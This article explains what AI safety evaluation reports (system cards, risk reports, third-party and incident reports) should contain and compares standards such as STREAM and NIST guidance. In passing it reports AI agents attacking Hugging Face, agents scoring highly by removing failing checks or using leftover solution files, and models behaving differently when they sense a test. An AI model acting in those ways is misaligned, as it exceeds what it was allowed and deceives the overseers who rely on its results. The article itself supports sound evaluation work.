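# Reporting standards for AI safety research: what a report must contain and how that affects its credibility

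## What safety research reports are and who relies on them

AI safety reports describe what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, along with the tests behind those findings. The companies that build the systems write many of these reports, and nonprofits, government institutes and academics write others. Most readers cannot run the tests themselves, especially before a model is released, so they rely on the report. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators described a field without standards for what their reports include or leave out, and Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, called transparency "quite poor overall".

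### The kinds of report

Research papers are the most familiar kind. Academics or company scientists write them, and other researchers review them to decide whether to publish the work and then whether to build on it. Tests often first appear in papers and are later used in other kinds of report. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for instance, included a modified version of ProtocolQA, a published benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse.

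A model report, also called a system card or model card, comes from the developer and usually appears with the model. It bears on whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for the general public and has extra blocks on risky biology and hacking requests, while Mythos is for vetted users and has fewer blocks. The tests in the report are part of the case for releasing two versions. Outside readers include governments, customers and other researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, argues that governments and third parties need this evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. It argues that the evidence matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that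 make up the trained model), because the developer often cannot undo such a release.

Company risk reports assess whether the overall risk from a developer's models, considered together and with their safeguards, is acceptable. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages, compared with a little over 100 for an earlier edition. Each of the company's model reports states how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report.

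Third-party evaluation reports come from outside testers such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and SecureBio, which specialises in biology. Developers use these reports as a check before launch, and other readers use them as a second opinion. Anthropic writes that input from external evaluators contributes to its launch decisions.

The developer or an outside investigator writes an incident investigation after something has gone wrong. Its readers include the people affected and legislators who may want new rules. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered, including which period and models its review of 141,006 test runs covered and whether there were any other incidents. Investigations also change what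 developers do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes strict new controls on training and testing after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and gave recent incident disclosures as the reason.

A closely related type of report covers misuse by outsiders. For example, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of people who abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026.

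### The basic terms, through one example

A company that wants to know whether its new model could help someone turn a known virus into a weapon starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how, and what help would make a difference. In Anthropic's version, called CB-1, people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help in making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon and using it to catastrophic effect.

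A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether the model could give that kind of help. It is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic used the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. That number means very little without a baseline, which is another score to compare it with. Human experts averaged 0.221, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that as notable.

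A model that refuses to answer will score badly whatever it knows. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for everything done to bring out a model's full ability, including prompts, tools, extra training and effort. Anthropic found that refusals were lowering its model's scores on several biology tests, so it took some of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which had the safeguards against harmful answers removed but still refused occasionally.

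Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, but companies use the word loosely. In Anthropic's biology red-teaming, for example, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0.

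A human uplift study is an experiment in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it with ordinary tools such as internet search. The uplift is the difference between their results. Other exercises can easily be mistaken for uplift studies. In one that Anthropic describes, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, spent 16 hours designing defences against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants who gave a rating called the task impossible without the model. But all the teams had the model, so the exercise did not measure what they would have managed without it.

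### Is it complete, was the test good, is the conclusion true?

These are three separate questions, and readers often confuse them. Completeness is whether the report gives readers details such as how many questions a test had, which version of the model took it, and how it was graded. McCaslin and colleagues state that their standard covers only completeness, not the quality of the underlying tests or of the risk judgements a company draws from them.

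A developer can report a weak test in detail. One of Anthropic's evaluations measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past gene-synthesis companies' screening for dangerous orders and still assemble into a virus. Anthropic reports the pass marks (five criteria, ten pathogens) and the result (Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one pathogen). It also explains that it doubts the test because the automatic scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that would never produce a functioning virus. The company intends to drop the test.

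A good test does not settle the conclusion either. Mythos 5.1 also did two long written tasks on acquiring a pathogen, scoring 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. Including the benchmark result, three scores exceeded their marks. Anthropic judges in its summary, with some uncertainty, that the model has CB-1 capabilities, and adds elsewhere that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. The caution seems right, since the scores measure performance on written material and the threshold concerns what people could achieve in the world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure such results mean much outside the specific settings of the test.

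Sometimes the reported numbers are wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 lists corrections to four sets of results within five days. A reader using a checklist on launch day would have found the required items but come away with the wrong figures. Conversely, a report with little detail can reach a true conclusion, but the reader has no good way to tell.

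### Rerunning a test and judging it

Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, define reproducibility as obtaining results similar to those in a paper or talk by using the same code and data, when available. Assessability is a weaker standard, which a report meets if a reader can judge from it how strong the evidence is, without rerunning anything.

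For safety tests, often only the weaker property is available. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed model report may not let anyone replicate all its results, because the work may involve private versions of the model, private tests or private scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and guides it through a task). There are decent reasons to keep these private. A helpful-only model will answer many of the requests that the public version blocks. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores, and some of the biology questions might help someone who wants to cause harm.

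Anthropic's report lists the websites the company blocked for Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of hard academic questions, so another laboratory could set up that part of the test in the same way. Outsiders can't do the same for the virology scores that came from a helpful-only snapshot. But they can see the expert baseline and the threshold Anthropic set, learn that it removed the safeguards, and decide how much weight to give a score of 0.58.

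A third party can sometimes assess more of a report than the public can, though reviewing nonpublic material is not the same as repeating a test. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, it cut some passages because they might help people misuse AI and others because they were commercially sensitive, but it gave METR the full text. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a later Anthropic risk report, the reviewers used five passages missing from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They try to mark where nonpublic evidence shaped their conclusions.

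### Where the model report came from

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one to two pages to go with each trained model, with results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The concern was bias. Researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers could not have learned this from the documentation. A model card has nine sections, which run from basic details and intended use through metrics and data to ethical considerations and caveats. The paper gives two worked examples, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. It lists a broad range of intended readers, including people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

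"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes nine sections for a model card, none of which is about weapons or loss of control. Developers of large language models kept the name "model card" but changed what the document contains.

Around the same time, researchers in the wider field were worrying about results that nobody could repeat. In 2019 NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, started a reproducibility programme with a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist for authors. Medicine already had CONSORT, a guideline on what to include when reporting a clinical trial. McCaslin and colleagues cite both the NeurIPS programme and CONSORT as forerunners.

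AI developers have not always published model reports reliably. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated its promises to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. The following spring, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and still had not published one a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming".

### Model reports in 2026

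By late summer 2026, Anthropic's version of the one-to-two-page record had grown to 212 numbered pages. xAI, which also trades as SpaceXAI, had published its Grok 4.6 card three weeks earlier, and that card's references begin on page 40. The page counts below come from the two documents' tables of contents.

| Subject | Anthropic, 1 September 2026 | xAI, 12 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical and biological tests | 16 pages | 3 pages |
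| Cyber | 14 pages | 3 pages |
| Alignment (xAI: "Behaviors") | 49 pages | about 2 pages |
| General capabilities | 40 pages | 21 pages |

Capabilities take up about a fifth of Anthropic's report and roughly half of xAI's. xAI's emphasis is deliberate, as it states that the card's primary purpose is to detail what Grok 4.6 can do and where it is most useful. Four months earlier, xAI had organised its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) around malicious use and loss of control. A company can therefore change the purpose of its model reports from one release to the next.

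Page counts measure room, of course, and a short section may be a good one. xAI's card also compares well on one point. The company took all eleven of its coding and office-work results from evaluations that outside firms conducted, while Anthropic ran the majority of its tests in-house. (One of xAI's outside firms, Cursor, helped develop the model.)

OpenAI publishes its Astra card as a single web page of around 248,000 characters, perhaps 80 to 100 pages in print. It opens with a dated change log, and some of the length comes from appendices on other products, which OpenAI added later in September. Earlier in the year, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

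Google's reporting is harder to classify. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews", and a card may rely on another one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's architecture and training data. The limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card is a few sentences long and ends with a pointer to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card. But Google DeepMind publishes the full results of its frontier safety evaluations in separate safety reports and only summarises them in the cards. Anyone who judged Google by the card alone would miss, for example, the Gemini 3 Pro report's explanation of how Google DeepMind built its threat models from published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement.

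## The sections a report needs at minimum

No single body decides what every AI safety report must contain. The outline below combines several standards, and nobody requires all of it. Most of it comes from three sources. STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a short post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of ISED, the country's industry department. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is guidance for outside evaluators that ten government institutes completed in July 2026.

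### An outline for a major report

1. Claims and summary. The main conclusions about what the model can do and how risky it is, and what the developer decided as a result. McCaslin and colleagues require both somewhere in the report, and most readers will want them at the front.
2. Question and threat model. Why the evaluators ran the test and which uses of the model the results apply to, as ISED asks. For misuse, McCaslin and colleagues also require the type of actor, the route to harm and the AI capability that would help.
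3. System tested. The exact version, its settings and any system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message). McCaslin and colleagues also want to know whether the developer released that same version.
4. Test construction and grading. How many questions there were, what form the answers took, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers. McCaslin and colleagues go into most detail here.
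5. Elicitation and conditions. The prompts, tools and computing budget, and which safeguards were on. The International Network also wants a record of the settings that evaluators tried and dropped.
6. Results with uncertainty. Each score with a range around it, which ISED proposes for almost all evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues add the number of runs.
7. Baselines. What people scored on the same test, who they were and how the evaluators recruited them. If there are no human scores, McCaslin and colleagues require a reason and some other comparison.
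8. Interpretation and decision. How much each test counted towards the conclusion and what results would have changed it, including any rule-out threshold. Both come from McCaslin and colleagues.
9. Limitations and disagreements. Where the results may not generalise, which is on ISED's list, and any notable dispute about what they mean, which is on McCaslin and colleagues'.
10. Interests and access. The evaluator's relationship with the developer, another of ISED's essentials. Audit cards, a separate proposed format, also cover the computing resources and data available to the evaluators.
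11. Withheld material. What the evaluators left out, why, and who has seen it. McCaslin and colleagues accept omissions of sensitive details if an independent party has received them and gives an attestation.
12. Version history. The publication date and every later correction. Neither STREAM nor ISED's list includes this, but the corrections to OpenAI's Astra report and xAI's Grok 4.6 report, made within days or weeks, show why readers need it.

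These twelve items don't each need a separate chapter. A report on thirty tests can give its threat model and overall interpretation just once, as McCaslin and colleagues allow. But it has to give the number of questions, the model version and the scores for each test, because these differ from test to test.

### STREAM in detail

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM in August 2025. They expected to revise it, but no second version appears to have followed. The three lead authors each wrote a draft that built on an earlier checklist for reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. They then merged the drafts and took comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

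The standard has 28 criteria in six categories. Each criterion has a minimum requirement that earns partial credit, and most have a further requirement for full credit. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category | Criteria | Example of the minimum | Full credit adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat model behind the test | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limits |
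| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions the model answered | If these were a subset, the size of the full test and how evaluators chose them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get past them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Model performance | 3 | A measure of uncertainty | The number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them |
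| Results interpretation | 5 | Some statement of how long safety staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure, such as dates or a number of days |

A test doesn't normally have to meet all 28 criteria. Six are about how people or an autograder marked open-ended answers, so they don't apply to a multiple-choice test. Three others cover the human baseline if the developer has one, and two cover its absence if not. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has to meet 20 criteria, and an open-ended test with an autograder and no human baseline has to meet 22.

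A developer can also get full credit for explaining why it skipped a step. A brief explanation is enough if it did not check an autograder against human graders, or if it ran no ablations (repeat tests with one condition changed, such as the tools or the safeguards). This makes sense in a standard for reporting, but it means a developer can score well after rather thin testing.

The interpretation category requires the most information beyond the test itself. Developers must estimate how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, and also over 12 to 24 months if they plan to publish the weights. The criterion about time for safety staff is there to prevent rushed interpretation of the results. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases left only hours or days between the results and the launch.

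One of the four goals the team set before drafting was to prevent superficial compliance, so they asked specific questions, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than vague ones about how the developer built the test. Another was to avoid creating much extra work. The team wrote sample answers for every criterion and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also wanted to keep dangerous or proprietary details out of public reports, and consulted biosecurity experts about which criteria might lead developers to disclose them.

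The remaining goal was for different reviewers to give a report similar scores. To test this, five people used a near-final draft to score two recent model reports, and the team then clarified the wording. The trial was small, and some of the wording still leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. For full credit on elicitation, for example, a report must describe the methods in "a high degree of detail", and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a page is enough.

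### One document, one kind of test

Under STREAM, everything a criterion requires must appear in the same document. If a developer leaves human scores on a benchmark out of its model report, it gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's designers published those scores in their own paper. McCaslin and colleagues want outside readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't miss something important.

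The rule is hard on Google DeepMind, whose cards often refer readers to earlier cards and separate safety reports, and it makes long reports longer. It still seems right for the evidence behind a release decision, because a reader on launch day may have a few hours, and a linked page can change or disappear. Developers can put extra detail elsewhere, and some of STREAM's sample answers refer to a company's safety framework for more.

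Version 1 of STREAM applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues started there because benchmarks are common in model reports and security specialists have studied chemical and biological misuse closely. People also seem to agree more about which capabilities would be alarming than they do for most other risks. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or to AI systems that improve themselves. But they warn that meeting STREAM is not sufficient for a red-teaming exercise or an uplift study, and that some criteria may not suit them.

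STREAM leaves out most of a modern model report. For Anthropic's September 2026 report, a reader could not use even a perfect STREAM score to judge the chapters on cyber, alignment and general capabilities, or the biology red-teaming and group exercises.

### What other bodies ask for

The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted broader voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks scored by software or another model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and the International Network's July document still links to the draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST institute that wrote the draft, CAISI, is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards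 for Super Intelligence.

The draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it advises evaluators to report measures of uncertainty and to qualify their claims to match their evidence. The draft mainly covers what models can do. Researchers at Princeton University objected in their comments that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that evaluators should also aim to measure reliability. The objection is fair, because two models can have the same average score even if one gives the same answers every time and the other varies from run to run, and a company choosing between them would want to know about that difference.

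The International Network, which CAISI helped found in 2024, built on the NIST draft. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for points of agreement. They published a preliminary list of practices and open questions in February 2026, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The July document is longer and is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests, many of whom will be new to the work.

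| Document | Status | Tests it covers | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Proposal, August 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | 28 criteria, from threat model to release decision | General conflicts of interest, contamination, version history, quality of the tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 (NIST) | Voluntary draft, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks | Clear objectives, suitable benchmarks, sound runs, uncertainty, qualified claims | Other kinds of evaluation, which NIST plans to cover later |
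| *Best Practice* (International Network) | Completed guidance, July 2026 | Existing automated tests, run by outside evaluators | Records of objectives, settings, tuning, grading and errors | Interpretation of results, conflicts of interest, building new tests |
| Canadian post (ISED) | Advice, 2026 | Any evaluation | Intent, method, system details, limitations with uncertainty, conflicts of interest | Human baselines, release decisions, how much detail is enough |

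ISED's post has two lists of five items that differ only in the last. The list of minimum items ends with conflicts of interest, while the "key takeaways" at the top end with selective disclosure, which means withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. An evaluator who read only the takeaways would miss the advice to disclose a relationship with the developer, so it is safest to follow both lists.

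The other documents have a strange gap on conflicts of interest. The International Network advises outside evaluators, whose value depends largely on their independence, but does not ask them to disclose who paid them. The STREAM criteria from McCaslin and colleagues cover some particular cases. For example, a report must state the developer's role if the developer helped create a benchmark, and must give the affiliations of human graders. But a report can meet all of the criteria without stating who funded an outside evaluation.

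The standards also differ in whether they emphasise keeping records or publishing them. The International Network tells evaluators to save complete logs of what the model received and produced, the grader's own logs, the exact version of the code, and the name of the company that served the model. The list of what it explicitly tells them to report is much shorter. It includes the purpose of the evaluation, how much reasoning effort the model used, the uncertainty in the results, and any sign in the model's output that it recognised the test. Evaluators who follow this advice can answer detailed questions later, but readers may not know enough to ask them. STREAM has the opposite weakness, since a developer could describe its methods in full but keep no logs that would let anyone check the description.

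### Getting the best from a model without inflating its score

McCaslin and colleagues worry most about tests that make a dangerous model look safe. The International Network shares that worry but also warns about tests that overstate what a model can do. If evaluators keep changing a prompt until the score rises, and then report the score on the same questions, they have partly fitted the prompt to those questions, and the model would probably do worse on new ones.

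The International Network calls tuning and scoring a model on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the test into separate sets. Evaluators look closely at two to five questions to see how the model behaves, use 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the score they report.

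Setting aside questions for tuning makes the final score less precise on small benchmarks. With 100 questions and a true score near 50%, the usual 95% range is about 10 points either side. If evaluators keep only 25 questions for the final score, the range grows to about 20 points either side. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that evaluators with a very large test can set aside a smaller share for tuning.

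STREAM has no criterion that directly covers whether a developer kept these sets apart. Its sample answer on elicitation describes testing methods on a subset of the questions, without stating whether that subset counted towards the final score. Mixing the sets makes the model look more capable than it is, which is the less harmful kind of error in a dangerous capability evaluation. The error matters more when a report compares two models and the evaluators spent longer tuning the prompts for one of them.

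### Fixed questions or flexible templates

Both ISED and McCaslin and colleagues worry that developers will game a reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues make their questions concrete because they think vague ones let developers give uninformative answers. ISED, by contrast, thinks rules that are too rigid may themselves encourage gaming or get in the way of better methods. It also wants the amount of disclosure to depend on the system's impact and risk.

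Concrete questions are more useful to readers judging a report. Readers can easily check whether a report gives the number of graders, while almost any report could be said to outline its methodology. A reasonable compromise would be to fix the questions for ordinary benchmarks and allow more flexibility for new kinds of test, where nobody yet knows which details matter.

ISED expects evaluators to use templates more often and links to one from the US institute, but it insists that templates stay flexible enough to cover different issues. STREAM includes a three-page template. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a July draft from NIST, offers another set. It covers documentation for the public, so it would suit a model report better than a technical account of one test.

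### Adapting the outline to other kinds of work

The outline fits benchmarks best. The International Network's document excludes uplift studies, red-teaming, most questions about agents, and tests of a model's tendencies. Authors who report on these have to work out some of the changes to the outline themselves.

An uplift study compares people who have the new model with people who don't, so the baseline is part of the test design. Readers need to know who took part, how the researchers divided them into groups, what tools each group had and how long they worked. STREAM's criteria for human baselines are a good starting point, since they cover recruitment, time, resources and incentives. The report should also state whether the comparison group could use older AI models. If it could, the study measures what the new model adds to older ones, whereas a comparison with internet search alone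 may overstate how much difference the new release makes.

The uncertainty in an uplift study also comes mainly from the number of participants, so a study with 20 participants and 500 graded answers is still small. For more advice on design, the International Network refers evaluators to the research organisation RAND, and McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance. They mention the controlled trial on planning and acquiring bioweapons in Anthropic's Claude 4 report as a test that could be very informative, but less so if outsiders can't examine the method.

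Red-teamers usually have no fixed list of questions, so the report needs to say how many people took part, what they knew, what access they had, and how long they spent. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample answer about a fictional model, in which the red team spent six weeks and 240 person-hours developing its methods, including 47 jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Readers need these details because a failure to find serious problems is much stronger evidence when the team has spent that long than when it has spent an afternoon.

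A red-team report should give the worst result as well as the typical one, because an attacker can ask for the same thing in hundreds of ways and may need only one good answer. The section on withheld material is also usually longer than in other reports. ISED warns that a complete public account of successful jailbreaks would give attackers step-by-step instructions. It suggests sending the methods securely to the developer or a government institute and publishing a general description of the data and set-up.

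An AI agent uses tools to work through a task, deciding on each step as it goes. Evaluators therefore test the model together with its scaffolding, tools and computing environment, and the report has to describe all of them. STREAM's additions for agents are the number of subtasks, what counted as success and how the evaluators checked it. The International Network adds that more reasoning effort generally improves performance, so readers can't interpret a score if the report leaves out the reasoning budget.

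Evaluators also have to check that the agent really did the task. The International Network lists ways models have scored highly without doing so, such as finding the answers online, removing checks that their code was failing, or using solution files left in the test environment. It advises evaluators to read transcripts, and to use another model to search for cheating when there are too many to read. The report should then state how many apparent successes the evaluators threw out. The network's members plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), so fuller guidance may be coming.

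Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving a user. A helpful-only version suits a dangerous capability evaluation, but to find out how often the released model deceives people, evaluators need to test the released model, because its safety training may affect the result. The prompts should also resemble real use, because testers who push hard for bad behaviour learn that it is possible but not how common it is.

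Such a test produces rates, so the report needs to state how many conversations the evaluators ran, how they chose the situations, and who or what decided which responses counted toward each rate. ISED gives the example of a model that counts another model's refusals and keeps misclassifying them, which pushes the measured rate up or down until human reviewers catch the error.

A model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. The International Network asks evaluators to report any case where the model mentions being tested and to discuss how this might affect the results. But a model may also notice the clues without mentioning them, and there is no settled way to measure that. A low rate of bad behaviour in a propensity report should therefore be interpreted more cautiously than a low score on a difficult exam.

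Incident investigations need the largest changes. The report explains what the system did and why the controls failed to stop it, and it gives a timeline instead of scores. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices that include some useful definitions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident happens when an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises limits set by its operator. A near-miss stops short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

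The phrase "without instruction" in that definition strongly affects how an incident is classified. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. A company might prefer that explanation to admitting that its agent broke the rules unprompted. An investigator should therefore publish or summarise what the agent had been told to do, so that readers can check the classification.

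The investigator also has to describe how widely they searched for other cases, one of the gaps Rep. Casar's office raised with Anthropic. How widely they can search depends on what evidence survives. The agencies ask operators to preserve the model's weights and computing environment as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also ask operators to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. An early report will probably contain gaps and some mistakes, so each new version should state what the investigators have learned since the last one and which claims they have withdrawn.

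## Tying the test to a claim about risk

A report can include every item in that outline and still leave readers unsure why its results justify a release. Readers need to follow the argument from a threat model to a capability, a test, a score, a conclusion and then a decision. Several of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers for STREAM concern a fictional test of laboratory troubleshooting. The table shows each step of the argument for that test, with an invented score and decision.

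| Step | Troubleshooting example |
| --- | --- |
| Threat model | A small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most tightly |
| Capability | Advice on specialised laboratory techniques at the level of someone with a doctorate, in a form that novices can use |
| Test | Multiple-choice troubleshooting questions about short descriptions of virology experiments |
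| Score | 52% |
| Conclusion | The model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, since even science undergraduates score 60% |
| Decision | Release without extra biology safeguards |

The developer has to give a reason for each step. In the sample answers, the fictional developer connects the test to the threat by citing its expert consultants, who often describe troubleshooting as a necessary step that takes very specific knowledge. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a set of best practices illustrated with hacking tests, also starts by connecting the threat model to the test's design. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that, in any safety plan, developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their testing. One assumption in the table is that novices who get good advice could carry it out.

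### Where the argument breaks

Without a threat model, readers can't tell who might benefit from the AI's help. Expert-level advice could help a group of novices a great deal but add little for a state laboratory that already employs virologists.

Tests often measure a capability less directly than they seem to. The biochemist Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that in some tests, a model must find errors that evaluators have added to published laboratory protocols. A good score on such a test is not direct evidence that the model can help someone whose experiment has failed. That person may have made mistakes while following a correct protocol, and may describe the problem poorly or leave out the detail that matters.

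Sometimes a report gives the scores and the conclusion but no rule connecting them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi describes a biology exercise from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its second biology threshold. thezvi agrees but wants to know what higher number would have changed that conclusion. The complaint is reasonable because readers can see the numbers rise from one release to the next but can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

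In other cases, a claim about risk has hardly any test behind it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from the model automating research and development was therefore very low. According to METR, the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. Staff who use a model every day know things that a benchmark can miss, but readers then need to know the survey questions, the spread of answers and what the company would have done if, say, five of the 16 had disagreed.

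The final step is deciding whether to release the model, which usually depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. A developer might reasonably release a model with a dangerous capability if it has good evidence that its safeguards will keep people from using that capability. A report that describes the capability tests at length but covers the safeguards in only a paragraph leaves out much of the argument for release.

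### Descriptive and normative claims

The claim that a model is safe enough to release is normative, because it depends not only on test results but also on how much risk is acceptable and who gets to accept it. A developer can therefore be right about a descriptive claim, such as "the model scored 52%", and still be wrong that the model is safe enough to release.

The distinction is central to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, in which Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that the conference demand better evidence from papers that make normative claims about the most capable models. They think the field has its standards backwards, because outsiders can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition result but not the tests behind a claim that a model poses little risk.

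They count a claim as normative if researchers use it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a release decision, or to argue that a model is above or below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. A benchmark score that supports no such argument is descriptive. The sentence "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", which is close to one of their examples, is descriptive in a table of results but normative in a summary that uses it to justify a launch.

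Authors could get around this rule by publishing the number and leaving readers to draw the conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly prevent this by also applying the rule to any paper that tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous hacking, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the results. Readers of model reports can apply the rule informally by underlining every sentence in the summary that calls a risk low, acceptable or adequately controlled, then looking for the evidence behind each one.

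### The claim inventory

Vishwarupe and colleagues would make authors do that work themselves, in a claim inventory. For each safety claim, authors would state its scope, the materials someone would need to evaluate it, and how openly they can share those materials. They would also describe any uncertainty that comes from limited access, changes to the model or its deployment, the choice of elicitation methods, or differences between the test and real use. The proposal is for conference papers, but the format would work in a model report too. An entry for the troubleshooting example might look like this:

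| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The model does not have expert-level ability to troubleshoot laboratory work |
| Scope | The tested version, answering written questions about virology; no images, chemistry or live coaching |
| Materials needed | Questions and answer key, scoring rule, exact model version, prompts and tools, novices' scores, threshold and the reason for it |
| Disclosure | Questions and answer key go to an independent reviewer; the rest is public |
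| Uncertainty | The released version had further training; users may find better prompts; multiple-choice questions differ from real requests |

Filling in the scope narrows the claim. This test covers only one part of what a developer might have wanted to write, that the model "does not help with biological weapons". Planning, acquiring materials and growing a pathogen would each need an entry with its own evidence. The release decision would also need an entry, which would have to draw on all the others.

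An inventory would also give outside evaluators specific claims to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments in which evaluators with employee-like access to a developer try to verify or falsify its safety claims. They can do this more easily when the developer has listed the claims one by one. But the inventory has no field for reasoning, so an author could list every prompt and scoring rule without explaining why the test is a good measure of the threat.

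### Why a low score can mean more than a high one

A rule-out threshold is a score below which evaluators conclude that a capability of concern is absent, and a rule-in threshold is a score above which they conclude it is present. McCaslin and colleagues reserve both terms for results that justify high confidence, and many tests have neither threshold.

The fictional troubleshooting test has only a rule-out threshold, at 60%. The developer reasons that choosing the right answer from a list is probably much easier than helping someone with real laboratory work, so a model that does worse than undergraduates on the test is very unlikely to be able to help in a laboratory. A model that scores above 60% may still be no use there, so the developer treats a high score as minor evidence of danger and a reason for more testing. Batalis makes a similar point with a geography question. Many people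 who couldn't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list in which the other options were London, Paris and Rome.

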